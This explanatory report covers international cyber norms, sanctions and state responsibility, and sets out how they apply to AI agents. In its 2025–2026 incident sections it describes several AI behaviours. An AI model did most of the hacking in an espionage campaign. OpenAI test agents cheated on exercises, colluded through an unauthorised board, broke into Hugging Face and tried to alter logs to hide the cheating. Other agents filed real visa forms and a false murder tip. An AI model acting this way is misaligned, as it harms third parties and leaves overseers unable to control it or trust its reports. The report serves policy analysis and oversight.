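The figure for 2016 comes from Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016). FireEye had good reason not to exaggerate the fall, since it sold protection against these groups. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast as its investigations became shorter and smaller.

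Better concealment might explain part of the decline. Recorded Future found that Chinese operations had become stealthier over roughly the five years before 2023, but that is weak evidence about 2014. FireEye also counted every kind of intrusion, while the pledge covered only commercial theft. The decline began before the pledge and extended to countries outside it, so it must have had wider causes. FireEye names Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against officers who used state resources for their own ends, public exposure, and American pressure. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, emphasised the embarrassment of exposure and the charges against the officers.

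Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies' networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It is harder to say whether they broke the pledge, because that depended on what they wanted the files for, and FireEye could not see where stolen data went. For example, one group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Those files could have helped a Chinese manufacturer, the Chinese navy or both.

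In his essay for RUSI, Lewis judges that the agreement collapsed after a few months, when Chinese organisations resumed commercial theft and the United States did not object. He attributes this to China considering the theft of technology to build up its own industry a matter of national security, a view the United States did not accept, and to the Chinese government being unable or unwilling to control private thieves.

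His explanation is convincing, but his date looks too early. In June 2016, nine months after the pledge, American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping it. The United States did eventually object in December 2018, when it charged two Chinese hackers and accused Beijing of breaking its promise. Most likely, exposure and criminal charges started the decline, the threat of sanctions made it steeper and produced the pledge, and China then kept the pledge for about a year at most.

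### Public attribution and sanctions as enforcement

No court or inspector enforces the norms, and taking a case to the Security Council would accomplish little against Russia or China, which can both veto action there. Governments have instead come to rely on publicly naming the attacker, often jointly, and then imposing asset freezes and travel bans on the people involved. The EU has a standing procedure for this, the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the July 2026 sanctions the EU's largest cyber package and the first it adopted in parallel with Britain.

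The accusers can cite the norms as a standard. After attacks on Albania's public services in July 2022, the EU declared in EEAS's *Cyber-attacks* that such behaviour "goes against agreed norms", which all UN members had repeatedly endorsed. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's statement on the Polish attack, told Russia to adhere to the UN framework but did not specify which norm Russia had broken. Many governments can easily join a statement that cites the norms this loosely, but such statements do little to settle what each norm forbids.

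Governments now respond faster to spectacular attacks, as the cases of 2017 and 2025 show, but not to spying or older operations. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned GRU officers for hacks that included the 2015 attack on the German parliament, according to Arab News' *UK sanctions senior Russian GRU officers over cyberattacks*. The French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) concerns intrusions into military email accounts that began in 2017. After delays this long, the officers who ordered an operation may have retired before they face any penalty.

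The penalties also don't always reach the people behind the attack. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations in July 2026. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, including GRU leaders, criminals and the staff of a media company, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Neither the EU's announcement nor Britain's identifies anyone sanctioned as an officer of Centre 16, the unit both blamed for the attack on Poland.

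The EU says the package significantly raises the costs of Russia's behaviour, but it offers no measure of those costs. Datasets of incidents can't supply one yet. CFR's public tracker of state-backed operations, for example, can list only those that someone has found and disclosed. Anyone counting the Polish attacks in the spring of 2026 would have missed the plant whose turbine stopped. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reports that Britain sees a link to hostile states in about 75 per cent of the incidents that affected its critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. That suggests states have not left such targets alone, but it can't show a trend without comparable figures for earlier years. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would also have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without them.

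The cases suggest that a penalty deters best before it is imposed, while the state still has something to lose. China reduced its intrusions when it had a presidential visit to protect and a large trading relationship at risk. Western governments have repeatedly named, charged and sanctioned Russian officers since 2018, yet Russia still appears to have attacked Poland. Britain alone has sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war in Ukraine, so two dozen more add little to what Russia has already lost.

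### Empty norms or young ones?

Sceptics can point out that states that negotiated the norms were among the first to ignore them. Russia's expert accepted a text protecting power grids in the summer of 2015, and by Christmas Russian hackers had apparently switched one off. Chinese hackers kept access to American water and energy systems while Chinese diplomats reaffirmed the same text in New York. If a government can make and break a promise without consequences, other governments cannot use that promise to predict what it will do.

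The political scientist Joseph Nye disagreed in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2022. He argued that unanswered breaches can weaken a norm but do not make it irrelevant, because it still lets a victim hold the attacker to account and helps the victim win allies for a response. Norms also take decades to develop. Two decades passed between the atomic bombing of Japan and the first major treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation. Nye's *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (2017) had already compared cyber and nuclear technology, while stressing how different their effects are.

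Nye was right about allies. Ukraine waited more than four years for Western governments to penalise the attack on its grid, while Poland got joint sanctions within seven months. But Poland belongs to the EU and NATO, and relations with Russia had collapsed by then, so the norms may have had little to do with the faster response.

The nuclear comparison is weaker. Lewis observes that the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the superpowers into serious talks, and that cyber operations, which do not threaten any state's existence, have not had that effect. Two decades of waiting will not produce restraint if the fear that led to it in the 1960s is missing.

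The evidence so far also goes against one of Nye's historical examples. European navies once hired privateers, private ships licensed to attack the enemy, and gave them up when their plundering became too costly. Nye thought governments might give up hired hackers for the same reason. But in July 2026 the EU and Britain described a growing convergence between Russia's intelligence services and criminal groups.

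He was on firmer ground with the domain name system, which most states leave alone because they need it themselves. No UN norm specifically protects it, however, so that restraint comes from self-interest. On the evidence so far, the norms have made it easier to accuse an attacker, but there is little sign that they have stopped an attack. Better evidence could still decide between the two readings:

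- **Choice of targets.** If the norms restrain anyone, hackers who already have access to many foreign networks should spare power grids and emergency response teams more often than other targets that are just as easy to damage. Investigators would need records of what intruders could have done as well as what they did.
- **Internal documents.** A leaked or declassified order in which a commander dropped a target because of a norm would be direct evidence of restraint. If large leaks of planning documents never mentioned the norms, that would support the sceptics.
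- **Criticism of friends.** A norm that governments cite only against their rivals may be no more than a weapon in the rivalry. It would look more real if a Western government condemned an ally's breach, or if countries outside both camps condemned Russia's.
- **The passage of time.** Nye's two decades, counted from 2015, end in 2035. If peacetime attacks on power grids are as common then as now, and the attackers still lose nothing that matters to them, his defence will have failed by its own timetable.

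## 2025 and 2026: AI agents cause incidents and reach the UN

The intruders who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 operated the circuit breakers themselves, working remotely. In 2025, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model, Claude, had done most of the hacking. In 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI disclosed several more incidents from their own tests and internal work. One of these incidents became the subject of a UN scientific brief.

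### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the campaign, banned the accounts involved, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted about thirty organisations worldwide and got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

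People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including searching networks for valuable databases, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also made errors that its operators had to catch, such as inventing passwords or reporting public information as secret.

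Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. If that is right, the incident fits the first case, an agent run by or for a state, though its purpose was espionage, which the UN's cyber norms don't cover. If the hackers were working for themselves, it fits the second, private misuse.

Anthropic made its accusation about two months after it detected the campaign. Western governments took more than six months to attribute WannaCry and the attack on Poland. Anthropic could move faster partly because the attackers were using its service, so it could examine their activity directly. But it can see only how people use Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

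### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were supposed to solve hacking exercises, but many searched for the answers instead. To get them, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

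This is an example of the third case, in which an agent does harm against or beyond its operator's instructions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate training runs leave notes for one another, and some reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team observes some of this around 26 May |
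| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test | On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal software service; OpenAI finds that they had also taken control of it, makes fixes and resumes testing | OpenAI tells the service's developer about a security flaw on 6 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the public internet and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
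| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | The public and law enforcement, but nobody has identified the agents' operator |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | The public |

Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, one of two organisations that reviewed the agents' behaviour, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events. The agents ran code on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

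Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's role. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the unusual activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the breach until Hugging Face wrote about it. The two versions are largely compatible, given the dates in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's monitoring had picked up pieces of the agents' activity since May, but nobody there linked it to an attack on another company until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

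During those four days, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it but not whose system it was. It reasonably guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. That guess implied a person with hostile aims, but there was none. A government in the same position might have wrongly suspected a rival state, as the United States did over Solar Sunrise.

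Hugging Face, the victim, also needed AI to work out what had happened. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Many victims would not have the equipment or staff to do the same.

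On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and Redwood Research and METR, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had engaged both reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR's review would address specific questions and not search comprehensively for root causes. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI to learn how its staff handled the alerts.

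### Visa forms and a false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a number of smaller incidents from its own tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a flaw in its software;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that required a fee or an access token;
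- getting around limits on a tool for retrieving web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company named none of the organisations, partly at their request, but details of two incidents became public. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

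The other incident involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips on unsolved murders. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the false tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. On 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent the tip, the company told the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter had stopped the tip before any detective saw it.

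These incidents also belong to the third case, and Anthropic says they had minimal impact. It considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September. One of those cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts of agents' work to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. So a company can keep a full record of its agents' work and still take half a year to notice an incident one of them caused.

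The White House demanded that AI companies report such incidents on the same day that the October report came out, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had largely decided for itself what to look for and when to tell those affected.

### The UN's scientific panel studies the breach

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports and shorter briefs on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The mandate covers only the "non-military domain". The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can set out options but cannot tell governments which to choose.

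The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. In a preliminary report in July 2026, covered by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the Panel had already warned that science could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions. The breach of Hugging Face gave the Panel a detailed example from outside the laboratory.

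On 21 September 2026 the Panel published a brief on the breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that the three conditions for it had all been present in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

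The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives two explanations. The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would help with both problems, but agents that can understand safeguards may also plan around them.

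The Panel concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The brief reviews methods from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and leaves the choice among them to governments.

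The Panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term that usually refers to states dealing jointly with a threat to any one of them. Its reasons are that a failure at one company could spread to others and across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern.

The argument about information is the stronger of the two. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they established that they were investigating the same incident only when they compared findings on 20 July. The breach is weaker evidence about borders, since both companies are headquartered in the United States. Still, the agents picked their target because they inferred that it might hold the answers, and they could have inferred the same about a company abroad.

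### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated corporate misconduct as a technical problem. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the company gave the agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and left the limits weak.

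The three also criticise the Panel for writing that "agent activity" caused a server to fail, which leaves out the people who ran the test. They object to its statement that agents "willingly" took a risk for the group's benefit, because it credits software with motives. Tucker and his co-authors would rely on corporate liability instead, which doesn't require agreement on whether AI could one day escape human control. The Panel discusses liability but warns that it is hard to prove causation, to define reasonable care and to cover losses too large for a single firm.

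OpenAI's own report supports much of this criticism. Staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company resumed testing two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure during the same kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* takes a similar view.

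But the same report also supports the Panel. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and that training had rewarded it in at least one instance. Some agents then tried to alter their logs to hide the cheating. OpenAI did not intend any of this, and a more careful company could also train such an agent without realising it.

The critics overstate their disagreement with the Panel, which calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation". A note in the brief, which the critics quote, also traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. The critics and the Panel actually disagree about what to do about those choices.

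If Tucker and his co-authors are right, rules should address the companies that build and run agents, and national courts could do much of the enforcing. An international agreement might only need to commit each government to making its companies pay for the harm their agents cause. If the Panel is right, companies would also need rules on how they train and test agents before any harm occurs. Governments would also need rules for themselves, such as a commitment to share incident reports. Neither approach involves rules addressed to the agents.

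The near misses support the Panel's broader approach. The false tip in Philadelphia seems to have caused the police very little loss, so a court would have little to compensate. But it showed that an agent could send false evidence to a murder inquiry without its developer noticing for weeks. Liability gives a company little reason to look for such incidents and some reason to avoid looking.

### The Global Dialogue and the ITU focus group

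The resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the Panel's reports are meant to inform. The United Nations describes it as a platform for governments and others to discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned. This mandate does not include making rules. The Panel covers only non-military AI, so it cannot give the Dialogue assessments of agents that armed forces use.

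The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López, the chair of the Global Mechanism, co-chaired it. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the Panel avoided policy recommendations but called for urgent and courageous regulation, which barely counts as "non-prescriptive".

The delegations at the meeting found little common ground. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

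The most common theme was giving all countries access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. EJIL: Talk! describes this as the subject on which the Dialogue "could actually deliver some commitments", which implies that the first meeting had not yet done so. The theme matters to countries with little AI industry, but it has little to do with agents that exceed their instructions.

The delegates also met too early to discuss the breach of Hugging Face. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to it. The next session is in New York in May 2027. Delegates who meet once a year can draw lessons from such an incident, but they cannot help to manage one.

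The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, took up a narrower task on 9 July 2026, when it launched a focus group on AI agents. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) describes the group, which is to develop ways to make agents identifiable, keep them within limits and hold them answerable to the people they act for. The ITU worries that agents can impersonate people and make decisions that nobody authorised.

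A focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists, so this one cannot oblige a company to do anything. But its subject is closer to the incidents of 2026 than anything the Dialogue discussed at length. If OpenAI's agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the day it detected them. The identifier would have to work even if the agents did not cooperate, because some of them tried to hide what they had done.

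The UN has so far divided the subject by who uses the AI and for what. The Global Mechanism deals with states' use of ICT in international security, while the Panel studies AI outside the military. This division is hard to apply during an incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have known whether a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or another company's test had caused its breach, or therefore which of these bodies the breach concerned.

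## How far existing international law and the eleven norms cover AI agents

Suppose an AI agent disables the network of a public hospital in another country. For three days, doctors cannot open patient records, surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances take patients to other towns. Who ran the agent determines what that country's government may demand, and from whom. It could have been a military cyber command, a criminal who rented the agent from a company, or a company that was only testing it.

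### Whose act is it? Articles 4, 7 and 8

Three of the Articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001 settle most questions of legal attribution.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including a military cyber command, is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that the actions of any agent a command deploys are therefore attributable to the state, because it does not matter whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action.

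Under Article 7, the state is also responsible for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and later killed him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible even if the officers had defied their superiors, because they had used their official status and the means that came with it. Spain had argued in 1898 that without such a rule, a government could always claim that an official had acted without orders, and the victim could rarely prove otherwise. The same reasoning applies to software, since a government could just as easily claim that its AI agent had malfunctioned.

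Article 7, though, concerns disobedience by officials rather than by software. Haataja (2021) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility* that attribution depends on whether the official who used the software acted with apparent state authority. If a command launches an agent on orders and the agent departs from its instructions, Article 4 is enough to attribute the conduct to the state. Article 7 matters when an officer launches the agent against orders. The state then avoids responsibility only if the officer acted privately, for instance to sabotage a competitor of the family firm. Even then, Haataja expects the attack to look official if it came through servers known to belong to the state.

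Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons and companies counts as a state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (Mačák, 2016) treats these as three separate tests, so a victim needs to satisfy only one of them. Control is hard to show. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, were not acts of the United States, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels and even selected their targets. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in 1999, but the Court kept to its own in 2007.

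Governments accept that these rules apply to cyber operations. In the national positions that the CCDCOE collects, Australia lists the same grounds for attribution, and Brazil relies on the general rules because states have not agreed on special ones for cyberspace. States have not agreed on special rules for AI agents either.

The conduct must also breach an obligation. The Commission's Articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether the state must have meant the harm depends on the obligation. Haataja gives the example of sovereignty, which a state can breach unintentionally, at least for governments that consider it a rule. The ban on intervention is different because it concerns coercion, and a state can hardly coerce another by accident.

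### What due diligence requires

If no state ran the agent, the hospital's government has to look for a state that should have prevented the harm. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, decided in 1949 after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, without finding that it had laid the mines. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but the court inferred from the circumstances that it must have known.

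Lawyers draw two versions of due diligence from this and later cases:

- **A duty to stop.** The experts of Tallinn Manual 2.0 thought that a state must take all feasible measures to end a seriously harmful operation from its territory once it knows, or should know, about that operation. Most of them rejected a general duty to take preventive measures.
- **A duty to prevent.** Environmental law requires states to regulate dangerous activities in advance, because they know the risk even if they do not know when an accident will happen. Just Security applies this idea to agents. In its view, states "arguably" have to exercise care when they let companies develop and deploy agents on their territory, whether the danger is malfunction or misuse.

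The difference between a duty to stop attacks and a duty to prevent them matters a great deal when an attack lasts forty seconds. By the time a government learns of it, there is little left to stop, though officials can still have other copies of the agent shut down, secure the records and investigate. A duty to prevent would apply earlier and could, for example, oblige the government to make companies test agents on isolated networks. But states have not agreed that even the duty to stop legally binds them in cyberspace, and the duty to prevent has less support still, although it would help more.

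Under either version, the government itself has to know. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI staff saw some of their agents break rules weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, but a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. A law that makes companies report such incidents therefore gives the government the knowledge that triggers its duty. A government might prefer not to ask, to avoid this duty, but a court could still infer that it must have known, as in *Corfu Channel*.

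Another limit is that, under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government whose neighbour allows reckless tests may therefore have to wait for an accident before it can claim a breach of that duty.

### The military agent that went beyond its target

Suppose a cyber command orders its agent to disable a foreign arms manufacturer. The contractor that manages the manufacturer's network also manages a hospital's, and the agent takes down both networks. The command's state is responsible for the hospital outage under Article 4. The officers' instruction to spare civilians does not affect attribution.

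The hospital's government has to prove that the agent belonged to that command. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that, according to the Tallinn Manual, traffic from government servers is usually not enough proof. The paper compares the American charges over NotPetya, which rested on several clues that pointed the same way, including code reused from earlier Russian operations. An agent that writes fresh code for each victim may leave fewer such clues.

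The government also has to show a breach. If the two countries are at war, humanitarian law gives hospitals special protection. In peacetime, most NATO members would probably see a violation of sovereignty. Britain would look for coercion instead, which is hard to show if the command never meant to touch the hospital. The dispute over sovereignty therefore matters more for straying agents than for deliberate attacks, where the British and Dutch views often lead to the same result.

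A state that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable probably can't excuse a breach by pleading that the agent malfunctioned. Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had assumed the risk, and a state that releases such an agent has probably done both.

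Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, reaches a similar result through causation. If a state deploys such a system without adequate testing or supervision, the harm that predictably follows is foreseeable, and only very unusual outside interference might break the causal chain. Marques describes this as where the law is heading, so a court might not go as far today. The argument still addresses Just Security's concern that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents act unpredictably. The command need only have foreseen that its agent might spread to civilian systems, not that it would attack this hospital.

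The command should also have examined the agent before using it. States that joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for compliance with international law. Tattersall and Copeland (2021), in *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, argue that reviewers can assess an autonomous cyber weapon without knowing exactly how it will do its damage, as long as they can predict or limit the effects. If they cannot, the state will probably have to restrict the weapon or not use it. This standard is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether any state applies it. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

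### The criminal who rented an agent

Suppose a criminal in one country uses an agent service run by a company in a second country to lock the files of the hospital in a third, then demands a ransom. This scenario is plausible. Just Security describes a month-long operation, starting in December 2025, that used Claude to steal data from several Mexican government agencies.

The criminal has committed a crime, but the attack is not an act of any state unless Article 8 applies. It would apply if an intelligence officer had told the criminal to attack hospitals. It would probably not apply if the intelligence service had only supplied money or the agent, since the Tallinn Manual treats supplying malware as general support. The state might still be responsible for that support as a separate wrong, as the United States was in the Nicaragua case. Chatham House (2026) calls the law's limits in constraining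 and punishing such proxies "important".

The state's responsibility is harder to determine if the intelligence service hires the criminal to attack a ministry and the agent also takes down the hospital. The usual test is whether the extra harm was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. In an example from the Tallinn Manual, a company attacks one country's industrial systems on a state's behalf and the malware spreads to another country. The state is responsible for the harm in both countries, but it would not be responsible for an attack in which the company diverted the malware to a target of its own choosing.

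Haataja applies the same test to autonomous software and finds that the state would normally be responsible for what the software does, because it can only pursue the goal that people gave it. Haataja's claim that a software agent cannot act contrary to its instructions has become harder to defend, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to cheat on a test. If an agent attacks a hospital for reasons unrelated to its mission, the attack is harder to treat as serving that mission, and a court could decide either way. Attribution under Article 4 avoids this problem because the command is part of the state.

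If no state hired the criminal, the only duty a state may have breached is due diligence. The criminal's home state may be in breach if it knew about the operation and left the criminal alone. The company's state may be in breach if it learned that someone was using the service against hospitals and did not make the company close the account. But if the criminal ran an open-weight model on a computer at home, there would be no company to restrain.

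### The company agent that left its test

Finally, suppose a company is testing how well its agent can hack. It tells the agent to stay inside a practice network, but the agent reaches the internet, mistakes the hospital's server for part of the exercise and disables it.

No state organ took part, so Articles 4 and 7 do not apply. Article 8 does not apply either, because no government instructed, directed or controlled the test. Even if a government had commissioned the test, a state does not generally accept the risk that a private party will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully.

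The company's government probably knew nothing about the test. To establish a failure of due diligence, the hospital's government would have to argue that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face put every government that hosts AI developers on notice. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a duty of prevention that states have not accepted for cyberspace.

Criminal law adds little coverage. After two models left their test environments and attacked another platform, Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab, said that a prosecutor would have to show that the company was "at least reckless", and that such a case would be unlikely to succeed. But Calo added that proving a company could have anticipated such an attack should be easier now that one has happened.

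So the hospital is left with a civil claim. If it sues at home, it may win a judgment that the company's country does not enforce. If it sues abroad, it may have to prove carelessness under foreign law with evidence that the company holds. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability rules tied to territory suit cross-border AI harm badly and looks for better models in nuclear energy, vaccine injury and environmental law. Two of them would help here:

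- **Strict liability.** The company would pay if its agent caused the damage, whether or not it had been careless.
- **A pooled fund.** Companies would pay in together, and a well-designed fund could compensate the hospital even if nobody identified the agent's operator or the operator went bankrupt.

Neither model requires states to settle whether due diligence binds them. But governments would have to write the models into national law or a treaty, and Tran warns of structural limits on how far they transfer to AI.

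### What the hospital's government may do

The same damage leaves the hospital's government with very different options.

| Response | Military agent | Criminal's agent | Company's test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand reparation from a state | Yes, after proving attribution and a breach | Only if a state was behind the criminal or breached due diligence | Only if the company's state breached due diligence |
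| Take countermeasures | Yes, against the responsible state | On the same conditions | On the same conditions |
| Prosecute someone | Possible, but the officers are abroad | Yes, if other states cooperate | Unlikely without recklessness |
| Sue for damages | Usually barred, since states have immunity in foreign courts | Possible, if anyone finds the criminal and the money | Possible, against the company |
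| Plead necessity to shut down servers abroad | Only during an emergency | Only during an emergency | Only during an emergency |

Necessity is the only exceptional ground here that does not require a responsible state. Under the Commission's Articles, a government may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair another state's essential interests. If the agent is still spreading to other hospitals from servers abroad and nobody there responds, the victim's government might lawfully break into those servers to stop it. Once the attack has ended, there is no imminent peril, so the government can no longer rely on necessity. The Articles also leave open whether the government must compensate the servers' owner.

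Existing law and the norms cover the test agent least. If a military agent causes harm, a state can face a claim for reparation. If a criminal uses an agent to cause harm, governments broadly agree that the criminal has done wrong, and they have treaties for pursuing criminals together. Harm from the test agent may involve no responsible state and no crime. In that case, the hospital would have to try to recover its losses from a foreign company.

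### Sorting the eleven norms

The norms agreed in 2015 concern states' use of ICT and do not mention whether a person or a program chooses each step. They therefore cover agents in general, but some of their wording fits agents badly.

| Fit | Norm | Application to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Cooperation (a) | States can cooperate on the security of agents as on that of other software |
| Unchanged | Judging incidents (b) | Before accusing a state, a victim should consider that an agent may have acted against orders |
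| Unchanged | Crime and terrorism (d) | Covers the criminal who rents an agent, but not an accident |
| Unchanged | Human rights (e) | Applies when a government uses agents for surveillance or censorship |
| Unchanged | Protection at home (g) | The hospital's government should protect its network from agents as well as from people |
| Needs interpretation | Territory (c) | Does "knowingly" mean knowing of the attack or knowing of the risk? |
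| Needs interpretation | Requests for help (h) | The text concerns "malicious" activity. Does a malfunction count? |
| Needs interpretation | Supply chain (i) | Is a model's unwanted habit a "harmful hidden function" if nobody put it there? |
| Needs interpretation | Vulnerabilities (j) | Is a model's tendency to break its limits a vulnerability? |
| Misses straying agents | Critical infrastructure (f) | Covers an agent that a state aims at a hospital, but not unintended damage |
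| Misses straying agents | Emergency response teams (k) | Covers activity meant to harm the teams' systems, but not accidents |

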